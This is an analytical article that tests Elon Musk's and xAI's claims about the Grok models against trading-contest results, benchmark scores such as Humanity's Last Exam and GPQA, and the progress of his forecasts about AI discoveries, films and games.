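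Before the release, most of the public excitement about Grok 4.20 came from Alpha Arena, a contest run by the lab nof1 in which AI models trade on financial markets without human help. A "mystery model" entered season 1.5 in the autumn of 2025. On 5 December, Jay Zhang of nof1 announced that the model was Grok 4.20 and that it had won with an average return of 12%. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reproduced his post.

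According to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project that used the contest's data, eight models traded US shares, each starting with $10,000. They were Grok 4.20, Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three Chinese models. Official trading began on 20 November, after about a week of tests, and ended on 3 December according to Aigazine.

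Each model traded in four parallel competitions, making 32 accounts and a total stake of $320,000, the figure Aigazine gave. The competitions seem to have differed mainly in the instructions the models received. One was a plain baseline, one concerned leverage (trading with borrowed money) and one was called "situational awareness". Reports disagree on whether the money was real. Gizbot called it virtual and Çelebi described a simulation, while Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models* described live trading and iGuides' *Вышла новая версия Grok. Ответы теперь составляют четыре нейросети!*, a Russian report, said real money was at stake. Real money seems more likely, but it makes little difference to what the result shows about Grok.

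Grok 4.20 made a profit in all four competitions, with an average return of 12.11%. It was reportedly the only one of the eight models with a positive average return. iGuides wrongly wrote that it was the only one of the 32 entries to make money. Four of the entries that made money were Grok 4.20's, and some rival accounts also did well. Aigazine listed one DeepSeek account at $12,890 and one GPT-5.1 account at $11,868.

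The average also hides how uneven Grok's own results were. Its best account finished at $14,673, a gain of $4,673. An average gain of 12.11% over four accounts comes to about $4,844 in total:

$4,844 − $4,673 = $171

If both figures are right, nearly all the profit came from one account, in the "situational awareness" competition, and the other three made a total of $171 on $30,000, or about 0.6%. Gaining 47% in two weeks usually takes borrowed money or a few large bets, and either can lose money just as fast.

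Luck could explain a good part of a 12% return. Suppose that eight traders have no skill at all and buy shares that typically move 2% a day. The contest covered nine US trading days, since Thanksgiving fell in the middle, and random moves grow with the square root of the number of days. The traders' returns would then have a typical spread (a standard deviation) of about 6%:

2% × √9 = 6%

Borrowing enough to double every bet would make it 12%. On average, the best of eight unskilled traders finishes about 1.4 standard deviations above the middle, which is roughly 9% without borrowing and 17% with it. Averaging four accounts lowers those numbers, by as much as half if the accounts traded independently. They probably didn't, because the same model was trading in the same market on the same days. So 12% would be a good result for a lucky trader, but not an amazing one.

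The secrecy adds to the problem, because the mystery model was winning when the public learned that xAI had made it. If it had come sixth, xAI would have had little reason to claim it, and few people would have heard that Grok 4.20 was bad at trading shares.

Most of the other models lost money, so Grok's lead over them was larger than its profit. Grok was still ahead some time after the official end, when Aigazine put its average account at $11,139 and GPT-5.1's at $8,912, with three Chinese models at about $6,000. That gap is some evidence of better or at least more careful trading, but it covers only one stretch of the market. Zhang had also acknowledged limits in the previous season, ForkLog reported. He said that language models do not handle series of numbers well and that his team had given them nothing else to go on. To learn much about trading skill, nof1 would have to repeat the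 contest over many separate periods, including some in which the market fell sharply.

Çelebi took the win as a sign of superior reasoning, but it doesn't prove that, since a model could also win by trading less often than its rivals, which saves on fees, or by happening to pick the right few shares. Musk joked about paying for GPUs, the chips that xAI trains its models on.

### Scores after the release

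Independent tests gave a calmer picture. LLMBase reproduces these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 48.5 |
| GPQA | 88.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 82.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (difficult computer tasks) | 40.9% |

The best model had scored 50 after the index changed in January 2026. Grok 4.20's score probably comes from the same version of the index, which would put it slightly below the best score from a month or two earlier. It would then be near the front, but well short of the large lead that the trading results suggested.

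According to Aigazine, Grok 4.20 came second on ForecastBench, a test of how well models estimate the probabilities of future events, ahead of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This is probably better evidence than the trading contest that the model forecasts well, because a forecasting benchmark can average over many separate questions.

Musk said that by the end of the beta, Grok 4.20 would be "an order of magnitude smarter and faster" than Grok 4, Aigazine reported. Taken literally, the claim that it would be ten times smarter failed, and it's hard to find a measure on which it is true. Grok 4.20 got 11.5% of the GPQA questions wrong, so for it to make a tenth as many mistakes as Grok 4, Grok 4 would have had to get 115% of them wrong, which is impossible. For Grok 4.20 to get ten times as many answers right on Humanity's Last Exam, Grok 4 would have had to score 3%, and it had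 scored far higher.

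## Was Grok 4 smarter than almost all graduate students?

Musk's best-known statements about Grok 4, made on the night of 9 July 2025, were claims about the model's present state. People could use the model that night, so they could check his claims immediately.

Musk opened the launch livestream by calling Grok 4 the "smartest AI in the world". According to the transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), he then said it would get perfect scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, "every time, even if it's never seen the questions before". He also promised near-perfect results in "every discipline of education" on the GRE, which many American universities use to select graduate students.

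*Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (PinkNews, 2025) quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 was "smarter than almost all graduate students, in all disciplines, simultaneously". Axios noticed that his claim grew stronger as he talked. A few minutes later he said Grok was "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", and a minute after that it was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), called it "the most intelligent model in the world".

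Musk also stated some limits. He confined the PhD claim to "academic questions", and said the model might lack common sense at times and had not yet invented a technology or discovered any physics. He called it "partially blind" because it understood images poorly, and described its tools as primitive compared with the simulation software that engineers use at Tesla and SpaceX. These admissions were fairly candid for a product launch, but they are hard to reconcile with "no exceptions".

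### What the claim would take

"In all disciplines, simultaneously" could mean only that no student could match Grok across the whole range of subjects. That is a low bar, since a good organic chemist usually knows no Biblical Hebrew. It could also mean that Grok beats nearly all chemistry students at chemistry and nearly all history students at history. Musk's phrase "better than PhD level in every subject" commits him to this second, stronger claim, at least for exam questions.

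Even that leaves out most of what graduate students do. Greenhalgh (2025), in a blog post written the day after the launch, objected that a PhD is evidence of commitment to producing knowledge, not a measure of how much someone knows. He added that language models cannot truly compete with people at producing knowledge, which is a much bigger claim and needs its own evidence. But he is right about the degree, because a doctoral student passes a few exams early on and then spends years on problems with no known answers.

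"PhD level" was already a familiar phrase in AI marketing. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, recalled that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had predicted "PhD-level intelligence" in June 2024. There is no agreed test for the phrase, so claims about breadth across fields, exam performance within one field and research ability each need separate evidence.

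### Humanity's Last Exam

Most of the evidence at the launch came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the test because leading models had begun to score over 90% on older ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalm 104.

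Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if all of them failed, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, because it might have guessed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers picked the final 2,500. About 24% are multiple-choice and 14% include an image.

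Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%, according to the journal version, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

Musk told the livestream audience that the best score any human could get was "maybe five percent optimistically". That is too low. The multiple-choice questions have at least five options, so somebody who knew nothing and guessed at all of them could expect up to:

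24% × 1/5 = 4.8%

Now take an imaginary chemist who gets 90% of the chemistry questions right and guesses at the rest:

7% × 0.9 + 93% × 4.8% ≈ 11%

No real chemist is likely to do that well across all of chemistry. A mathematician who could answer half the mathematics questions would reach about 23%, but those questions span many branches of research mathematics, and very few people know more than two or three branches well. So Musk's number was wrong, though his point about breadth was sound.

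xAI reported these scores for Grok 4:

| Version | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 without tools | all | 25.4% |
| Grok 4 with tools | all | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | all | 44.4% |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | text only | 50.7% |

The tools let the model run code and search the web. Grok 4 Heavy, which cost $300 a month, ran several copies of the model on the same question and compared their results, using roughly ten times as much computation. The best rivals with tools were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 26.9% and OpenAI's o3 at 24.9%, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*.

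All four of Grok's scores come from xAI's own runs. Artificial Analysis independently measured 24% on the text questions without tools, so xAI's score without tools looks sound. The scores with tools are harder to judge because the HLE questions and answers are public, and xAI did not say in its launch post whether it had stopped the model from finding them online.

xAI also wrote that Heavy was the first model to score 50% on HLE, and mentioned only further down the page that this was on the text questions. The gap between Heavy's two scores suggests how badly it did with pictures. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, counts 2,158 text-only questions in the exam, which leaves 342 with images. If both of Heavy's runs used the same settings:

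all questions: 44.4% × 2,500 = 1,110 right

text questions: 50.7% × 2,158 ≈ 1,094 right

image questions: 1,110 − 1,094 = 16 right out of 342, or about 5%

That is close to what blind guessing would earn. "Partially blind" was, if anything, a kind description.

### Why HLE cannot settle the claim

Nobody gave the exam to a group of graduate students, so there is no student score to compare with Grok's 25.4%. *ReThinker* puts the average for human experts above 90%, but Phan and colleagues report no such test. The figure may refer to experts answering questions in their own narrow speciality. Even then it looks too high. When Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 200 questions, the experts disagreed with about 15% of the official answers, which would limit their own score to about 85%.

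The exam is also not a fair sample of what a graduate student should know, because contributors kept only questions that the models of 2024 got wrong. A score of 25% means that Grok 4 could answer a quarter of those questions, not that it knew a quarter of graduate-level science. The score shows progress over the earlier models, but it is little evidence of how Grok 4 compares with graduate students.

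Contributors did not use any Grok model as a filter, but the early results don't suggest that this favoured Grok. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, slightly below the 4.1% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the filters.

The same selection let mistakes through. A question with a wrong official answer almost always defeats the models, since a model that answers it correctly gets no credit. Suppose that only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answers, and that all of those passed the filter:

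3% × 70,000 = 2,100; 2,100 ÷ 13,000 ≈ 16%

A small error rate among all the submissions would become a large one among those that were kept. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers did not expect them to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, checked the official answers to all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-search program and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse found published research contradicting about 30% of the answers and supporting about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology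 answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues replied by checking biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They used several reviewers for each question and let the question's author respond. When they counted every question to which even one reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong. Roughly a sixth to a third of the answers in these subjects are doubtful, which is a lot for an exam that companies use to claim leads of a few points.

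A larger clean-up, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, so these counts don't mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong. Still, the models tested typically scored 8 to 10 points higher on the new version. Grok 4.1 Fast, a smaller relative of Grok 4, rose from 19.9% to 29.0%. On the questions with corrected wording or answers, it rose from 8% to 43%.

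Those gains may be slightly overstated. The team works for Alibaba, which makes two of the tested models. The team also used leading models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so a wrong official answer would have been harder to spot if the models gave the same answer.

If Grok 4 had gained as much as the smaller related model, it would have scored about 34% without tools. The errors probably made Grok 4 look somewhat worse than it was, but they would have lowered human students' scores too, so correcting them doesn't help us compare the two.

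### Exams that people have also taken

GPQA is a better test of the claim about single subjects, because specialists have taken it. It consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, they reported that people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with half an hour per question and access to the web. OpenAI later gave the hardest part of the test to people with PhDs, who scored about 70%.

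Grok 4 scored about 88% on that same part in runs by both xAI and Artificial Analysis. This is the best evidence for Musk's claim, because Grok 4 answered hard questions in all three sciences better than people who had trained for years in the relevant subject. Its 18-point lead is too large to be luck, even though this part of the test has only 198 questions.

GPQA is also limited because its questions are multiple choice, so test-takers can find the right answer by ruling out the others, and because it covers no law, history, economics or engineering.

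Musk gave no SAT or GRE results for Grok 4, and xAI's launch post lists neither test. High scores are very plausible, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got 169 out of 170 on the verbal part of the GRE, 163 on the quantitative part and 4 out of 6 on the writing part. A perfect SAT "every time" is a much stricter standard because it allows no mistakes, and some SAT questions use graphs, which Grok 4 read poorly. The GRE also doesn't test every discipline. Its general test covers reasoning and writing, and by 2025 separate subject tests existed only for mathematics, physics and psychology. Both the SAT and GRE are entrance exams, so excellent results would show only that Grok could qualify for admission, not how it compared with graduate students in their own fields.

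Grok 4 Heavy's reported mathematics scores varied with the type of question. According to Metacast's transcript, an xAI researcher reported a perfect score on the 2025 AIME, where each answer is a whole number. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs, xAI reported a score of 61.9%, higher than any other model it listed. However, the olympiad's problems and solutions had been public since March.

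The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took place a week after the launch. MathArena, which tests models on competition problems too new for them to have seen, had people with olympiad experience grade the models' proofs. Grok 4 scored about 12%, or 5 of the 42 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31%. A bronze medal required 19 points, or 45%. Many of Grok 4's answers gave a result with almost no argument. It scored higher when MathArena ran it again with a different prompt, but still fell short of bronze.

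This result is weaker evidence against the claim than it may seem, because the contestants are among the best school-age mathematicians in the world, and most graduate students in biology or law would score close to zero. But mathematics students have to write proofs that others can check. Grok 4 was weak at this, and it did worse than a rival model released months earlier.

ARC-AGI-2 is a puzzle test on which academic knowledge doesn't help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Grok 4 solved 15.9%, nearly double the 8.6% of Claude Opus 4. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, confirmed the result on puzzles that xAI had never had access to, its president Greg Kamradt told Scientific American. This makes the score one of the most trustworthy from the launch, but it is also one of the least impressive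 compared with human scores, because members of the public who tried the puzzles solved about 60% on average.

### The work that graduate students do

Graduate students read papers, plan experiments, write and debug code, and can spend months on an idea that turns out not to work. No published test gave Grok 4 comparable work, so the evidence here is indirect.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out tasks on their own, came closest to testing this. It gives a model software tasks of various lengths, measured by how long skilled people need to do them, and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Grok 4's estimate was about 1 hour and 50 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3. The estimate was rough, with a range from 48 minutes to nearly four hours. At an 80% success rate, Grok 4's estimate was lower than o3's. These were good results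 for July 2025, but the task lengths were far short of the months that a graduate research project takes.

Grok 4's results were more favorable on Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for many simulated days, ordering stock and setting prices. Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for a human. This was the only test in xAI's launch post that included a human result, but that result came from one person's single attempt, while the models had five runs each. The test is some evidence that Grok 4 could stick to a plan, which earlier models often failed to do.

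Early users had mixed experiences. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the education company DataCamp, told Scientific American that Grok was strong on mathematics and programming and that its reasoning was ingenious, but it fell short when he asked it to analyse a 170-page PDF. That failure is relevant to the comparison with graduate students, because reading long documents with charts is a large part of graduate study. Other users found that Grok made simple coding mistakes more often than Claude or Gemini.

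xAI's demonstrations also showed the difference between a good answer and good research. Grok 4 produced an animation of two colliding black holes, after searching the web and reading part of an undergraduate text. The presenter pointed out that it had used an approximation that is incorrect near the centre of a black hole, and that Grok had been open about this. The result was roughly right and very quick. A supervisor would probably have accepted it as a first draft. xAI also mentioned that scientists at the Arc Institute, a medical research centre, were using Grok to search experiment logs and choose hypotheses, but gave no figures on how good the choices were.

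Graduate students also need to recognize when they don't know something. Zhai and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in its HLE answers and measured the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. On the corrected exam, Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap of the seven models in their table, at 63 on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 32 for the best model. Grok 4 itself may have been better, but shortly after its launch, Buntz (2025) pointed out in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* that xAI had published nothing on how often the model made things up.

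### The case for Musk and the case against him

A defender of Musk can fairly say that critics kept changing the subject. He limited the PhD claim to academic questions, and Grok 4 did very well on those. It beat PhD-holders on GPQA questions in their own sciences and scored higher on HLE than almost any single person could. It also passed 50% on the text part of HLE about six months after the exam was published, while Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass that mark by the end of 2025. "Almost all graduate students" also leaves room for a few who are better, and the typical student is not an olympiad medallist and forgets most of what falls outside the thesis.

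However, Musk said "every subject, no exceptions", so one exception is enough to make the claim false. Students of art history and radiology must look at pictures, and Grok 4 appears to have got about one in twenty of the picture questions right. The evidence that it beat specialists comes from three natural sciences, and its results on the fresh olympiad suggest that its good final answers rested on weak arguments. "Humanity's Last Exam" had already warned that even a high score would not show an ability to do research.

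The claim was true of Grok 4's breadth. No graduate student could have answered such hard questions across so many subjects, and this would be true even if Grok's HLE scores were several points too high. This is the least surprising part of the claim, since most educated people would probably have said the same of earlier models.

The claim about exam questions within a single field was partly right. It was true for text questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and likely for many other subjects in which nobody compared Grok 4 with people, but Musk was wrong to say there were "no exceptions".

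Musk's claim was wrong if it covered the work graduate students do. Grok 4 could help a student with many tasks that take an hour or two, but nobody showed it doing a student's research, and it handled long documents and images poorly. Because Musk specified academic questions, he arguably never explicitly claimed that it could do this work. But "smarter than almost all graduate students" had no such restriction, and many listeners will have taken it to include their work. Nothing xAI published allows a test of the SAT and GRE claim, though something close to it was probably true.

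### How long Grok 4 was the "smartest AI in the world"

This claim was easier to defend than the one about Grok 3. Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4 at 73 on the version of its index then in use, three points ahead of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 also led the public models on ARC-AGI-2, GPQA and, by xAI's figures, HLE. An outside group ran or confirmed most of these tests, which was not the case for the strongest version of Grok 3.

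The claim was partly true on 9 July, but Grok 4 did not lead on every measure. LMArena voters ranked it around third, and MathArena's graders preferred Gemini's proofs.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 days after Grok 4. GPT-5 narrowly passed Grok 4 on Artificial Analysis' index, and METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The HLE organisers measured GPT-5 at 25.3% without tools, give or take 1.7 points, which is level with xAI's figure for Grok 4. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored only about 10%, so Grok 4 kept a clear lead there. For the rest of that summer, the case for Grok 4 as the leading model depended on which test was used.

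Grok 4 could reasonably be called the "smartest in the world" for about four weeks, and the claim remained arguable for about four months, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro surpassed it in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled Grok 4's score on ARC-AGI-2. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, it also reached 40% on the text questions of the uncorrected HLE, without the team of agents that Grok 4 Heavy had needed.

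On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 61.4%, well above anything xAI reported for Grok 4 Heavy. The exam is also becoming less useful, because the accuracy of its answer key limits how high a model can score. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* announced in September 2026 that the organisers had updated a separate version of the exam, correcting questions and replacing some easy ones with harder ones. Researchers can move to that version when models reach the limit of the original.

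## Forecasts that Grok would make discoveries, films and games

At the Grok 4 launch on 9 July 2025, Musk said that models would soon get every exam question right, and that the only real test left would be whether things work in reality. His examples in Metacast's transcript include whether a car drives and whether a medicine works. He also gave dates by which he expected Grok to pass that test.

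Musk expected Grok to "literally discover new technologies that are actually useful no later than next year", and perhaps by the end of 2025. According to TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*, he said he would be "shocked" if it had not done so by the end of 2026. Israel Hayom (2025) quoted his forecast that Grok might discover new physics in 2026, "and within two years, I'd say almost certainly".

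Later in the livestream, he predicted "the first half hour of watchable TV" for 2025, and the first watchable AI film and the first "really good AI video game" for 2026. He was talking about AI in general, but Scientific American reported the film and game forecasts as predictions about Grok 4.

In October 2025 he made similar promises about his own company. Video Games Chronicle's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a ‘great AI-generated game’* quoted two posts sent an hour apart. In the first, he wrote that xAI's game studio "will release a great AI-generated game before the end of next year". In the second, he said Grok would make a film that was "at least watchable" by the same date, and "really good movies in 2027". PC Gamer reproduced the first post, dated 6 October.

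| Forecast | Made | Due | On 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of watchable AI television | 9 July 2025 | 31 December 2025 | cannot be tested |
| Useful new technologies from Grok | 9 July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | not yet due |
| First watchable AI film | 9 July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | not yet due |
| First really good AI video game | 9 July 2025 | 31 December 2026 | not yet due |
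| New physics from Grok | 9 July 2025 | 9 July 2027 | not yet due |
| Launch of Grokipedia | about 5 October 2025 | about 19 October 2025 | about 8 days late |
| A great game from xAI's studio | 6 October 2025 | 31 December 2026 | not yet due, no sign of a game |
| A watchable film by Grok | 6 October 2025 | 31 December 2026 | not yet due |
| A full-length *Odyssey* by Grok Imagine | 22 July 2026 | 31 December 2026 | not yet due, seven minutes out |
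| Personalised shows and games at scale | January 2026 | 31 December 2027 | not yet due |

### New technologies and new physics

Based on Musk's own examples, a fair test of the technology forecast is whether Grok has supplied the main idea for a new invention that works in practice, rather than helped an engineer look something up. The best-documented results credited to Grok so far are in mathematics, and none of them is a technology in that sense. The forecast's deadline is the end of the month, and Musk's wording, "no later than", leaves little room for a later date.

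The physics forecast is harder to judge, partly because Musk didn't say what he meant by "new physics". Physicists usually use the term for a particle, force or effect that accepted theories don't cover, and confirming one can take years of experiments. Grok could propose a correct idea in 2026 that experiments haven't confirmed by July 2027. The forecast is much easier to meet if any original result that physicists accept counts. Musk also didn't say how Grok would make the discovery.

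### What mathematicians have credited to Grok

Grok's first contributions were closer to literature search than to discovery. *Sharp Lower Bounds for Dyadic Square Functions of indicator functions of sets* (2025) acknowledges that Grok recognised a function in the paper as the Takagi function, which mathematicians had studied for more than a century. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a study that xAI paid for but did not edit, also listed literature search among the model's strengths. Epoch found the model good at long computations and improving at proofs, its weak point on the 2025 olympiad.

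By May 2026 there was more to report. Ivanisvili and Xie (2026), in *Grokability in five inequalities*, presented five discoveries made in conversation with Grok, and were candid about how much each was worth:

- The most substantial concerns how much surface a convex shape can have in many dimensions, when surface far from the centre counts for less. Grok helped raise a lower bound by about 9%, the first improvement in that constant since 2003.
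- Another gives the exact best constant in an inequality about random plus and minus signs, for the case where exactly half the signs are plus.
- A third raises a bound from 1.28 to 1.2802. Ivanisvili and Xie call this improvement "tiny", but the previous record had taken about 20,000 hours of processor time, and Grok needed a few minutes and a request to tighten one step of the old proof.
- The fourth, about certain sets of whole numbers, is the third in another form.
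- The last is a pair of bounds that some experts already knew but had not published.

That makes three new results, one of them very small.

Chen, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Almost-Orthogonality in Lp Spaces*, described a more interesting contribution. The mathematician Anthony Carbery had asked whether a certain inequality always holds. It limits the size of a sum of functions, given the size of each function and how much they overlap. Grok Heavy found a simple family of functions that breaks it. Each function equals 1 on a patch of its own and on one patch that all of them share, and equals 0 everywhere else. Take ten such functions, and measure size by cubing the values and adding them up over the patches. The sum of the functions is 1 on each of the ten private patches and 10 on the shared one:

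actual size: 10 × 1³ + 10³ = 1,010

limit under Carbery's inequality: (1 + 9 ÷ 2^(2/3))² × 20 ≈ 890

The sum is too big, so the inequality is false. The mathematicians already had a counterexample from a random computer search, but it gave them no insight. Grok's counterexample had a clear pattern, which led them to the version of the inequality that could be true. They then proved that version for whole-number exponents, using a key lemma that was essentially Grok's.

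Grok's first write-up of the counterexample was long and contained numerical errors. For the hardest theorem in the paper, the humans supplied the main idea and Grok checked roughly thirty smaller inequalities. Chen and colleagues wrote that they would probably not have attempted such a long proof without AI. Two of the five co-authors work at xAI, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's tone. However, the paper links to the conversations, so readers can see who contributed what. Paata Ivanisvili is an author of both May papers, so this evidence comes largely from one mathematician and his collaborators.

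In July 2026 xAI announced that Grok 4.5, working inside a research agent called Capy, had helped find a counterexample to Graffiti Conjecture 284, which concerns networks and had been open for about 30 years. Kalak reports in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that Musk said it took minutes. The conjecture is one of hundreds that a computer program called Graffiti produced, many of which attracted little attention.

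### AI made the big discoveries, but Grok did not

Other companies' models had solved far more famous problems by then. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list three announcements from the summer of 2026. On 20 May OpenAI said its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another, had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which settled several questions posed by Paul Erdős.

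AI did make real discoveries within about a year of July 2025, at least in mathematics. Musk, however, had forecast that Grok would make them, and that they would be in technology and physics. Grok's mathematical results are original and useful to specialists, but far less significant than resolving the Jacobian conjecture.

Announcements are an imperfect way to compare models. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, warned that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none.

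### From watchable television to seven minutes of Homer

The forecast of half an hour of watchable television in 2025 cannot be tested, because "watchable" has no agreed definition. Such a programme would have been hard to make with Grok. In October 2025, xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, produced six-second clips, so half an hour would have required at least 300 of them.

The tool improved quickly after that. It generated 1.245 billion videos in January 2026, and a version released on 3 June added motion and sound to still images at 720p, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie* (2026). Tomorrow's World Today reported that Musk posted "Full movies by the end of this year" on 17 June.

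Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* had just opened, and Musk had attacked its casting for weeks, when he wrote on 22 July that Grok Imagine would make a full-length *Odyssey* before the end of the year. He said it would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Says That Grok AI Will Remake Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) reproduces the post. This is the easiest of his film forecasts to score because he specified the tool, the story, the length and the deadline.

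In late October xAI released the first seven minutes of its Odyssey. Loupia's *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (2026) reports that the director Dev Walker and a company called Wonder Studios edited the episode together from footage made with Grok Imagine, which can now generate clips of up to 15 seconds. According to Clarke's *Grok Imagine’s AI-generated Odyssey has arrived. Be afraid. Be very afraid* (2026), xAI called it the first of "a series of short episodes" intended to get criticism from film-makers. This was a noticeably smaller project than Musk had announced. In mid-November Aktuálně.cz's *Vzpoura průměrnosti. Elon Musk „natočil“ vlastní Odysseu. Jde o zcela zbytečný odpad* still mentioned only the first episode.

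The forecast will probably fail on length alone. Under Academy Awards rules, a feature film runs for more than 40 minutes, so xAI would need at least five more episodes of the same length. NTN24's *Fuerte rechazo al estreno de los primeros minutos de la adaptación* reported a Wonder Studios founder as saying that the first episode took less than two weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At that pace, one team could make about two more by 31 December. Several teams working at once could make all five, and money is hardly an obstacle, since even at $100,000 an episode a 90-minute film would cost about $1.3 million. But xAI has given no sign that it is attempting this.

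The forecast is also doing badly on its other terms. "Historically accurate" is hard to apply to a poem with a Cyclops in it. "True to the art of Homer" is easier to check, and the episode opens with a story that isn't in Homer. Clarke describes the scene, in which Odysseus pretends to be mad to avoid the war and Palamedes exposes him by putting Odysseus's baby son in front of his plough. That story comes from other ancient sources, and Homer never mentions Palamedes. The episode then follows Odysseus to Troy and ends with a caption that jumps ahead ten years, so most of it takes place before the *Odyssey* begins. Musk had not promised that this film would be in Greek, though some critics complained that the characters speak English. He had only said he was open to a fan's idea of paying Mel Gibson to direct one in Homeric Greek.

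The episode's reviews were terrible. The Guardian gave it one star and the Telegraph none. TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan* praised only the look of some landscapes and ships. In *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026), TechCrunch's reviewer thought a few moments could pass for real actors at sea, but would have struggled to sit through another seven minutes. Dislike of Musk and of AI films probably made some of these reviews harsher, but critics who found seven minutes too long are unlikely to call a whole film "watchable".

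The October 2025 forecast is a little easier to meet, because any film would do, and an outside film-maker could still release a decent one made with Grok Imagine. Musk's original forecast, which was about AI in general, is easier still. PetaPixel noted that a studio called Fountain O was already making its own AI version of the *Odyssey* in July.

### Games

xAI announced its game studio during a livestream in February 2025, when Musk invited people who wanted to build AI games to join the company. There is no sign that the studio had released a game by 6 December 2026. If one appears this month, a reasonable test of "great" would be an average review score above 80%, with AI having generated most of what the player sees and does. By comparison, two games that Musk worked on in the 1990s averaged 53%, Video Games Chronicle found.

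Grok has become much better at making games. The Free Press Journal's *First Really Good AI Video Game Can Be Expected Next Year* described a first-person shooter that a designer showed at the Grok 4 launch and had built with the model in four hours. Тітаренко's *Grok 4.6 написав 3D-шутер за 48 годин без допомоги людини* reported that Grok 4.6 built a 3D shooter in 48 hours without human help in August 2026. A month later, according to Allan's *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* (2026), Grok 4.7 produced a game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* from a single prompt, and Musk said that Grok would later make "photo-realistic and physics-precise games".

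These demonstrations largely bear out a more technical forecast that Musk made at the launch. He said Grok would generate a game's art, apply it to 3D models and produce a program people could run, "probably" in 2025 and "certainly" in 2026. But a working demo still lacks most of what makes a great game, one that people would choose to play for 20 hours.

In January 2026, before the studio had released its first game, Musk went further and forecast real-time shows and games "at scale, customized to the individual" for 2027, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says xAI will generate high-quality video games 'at scale'*.

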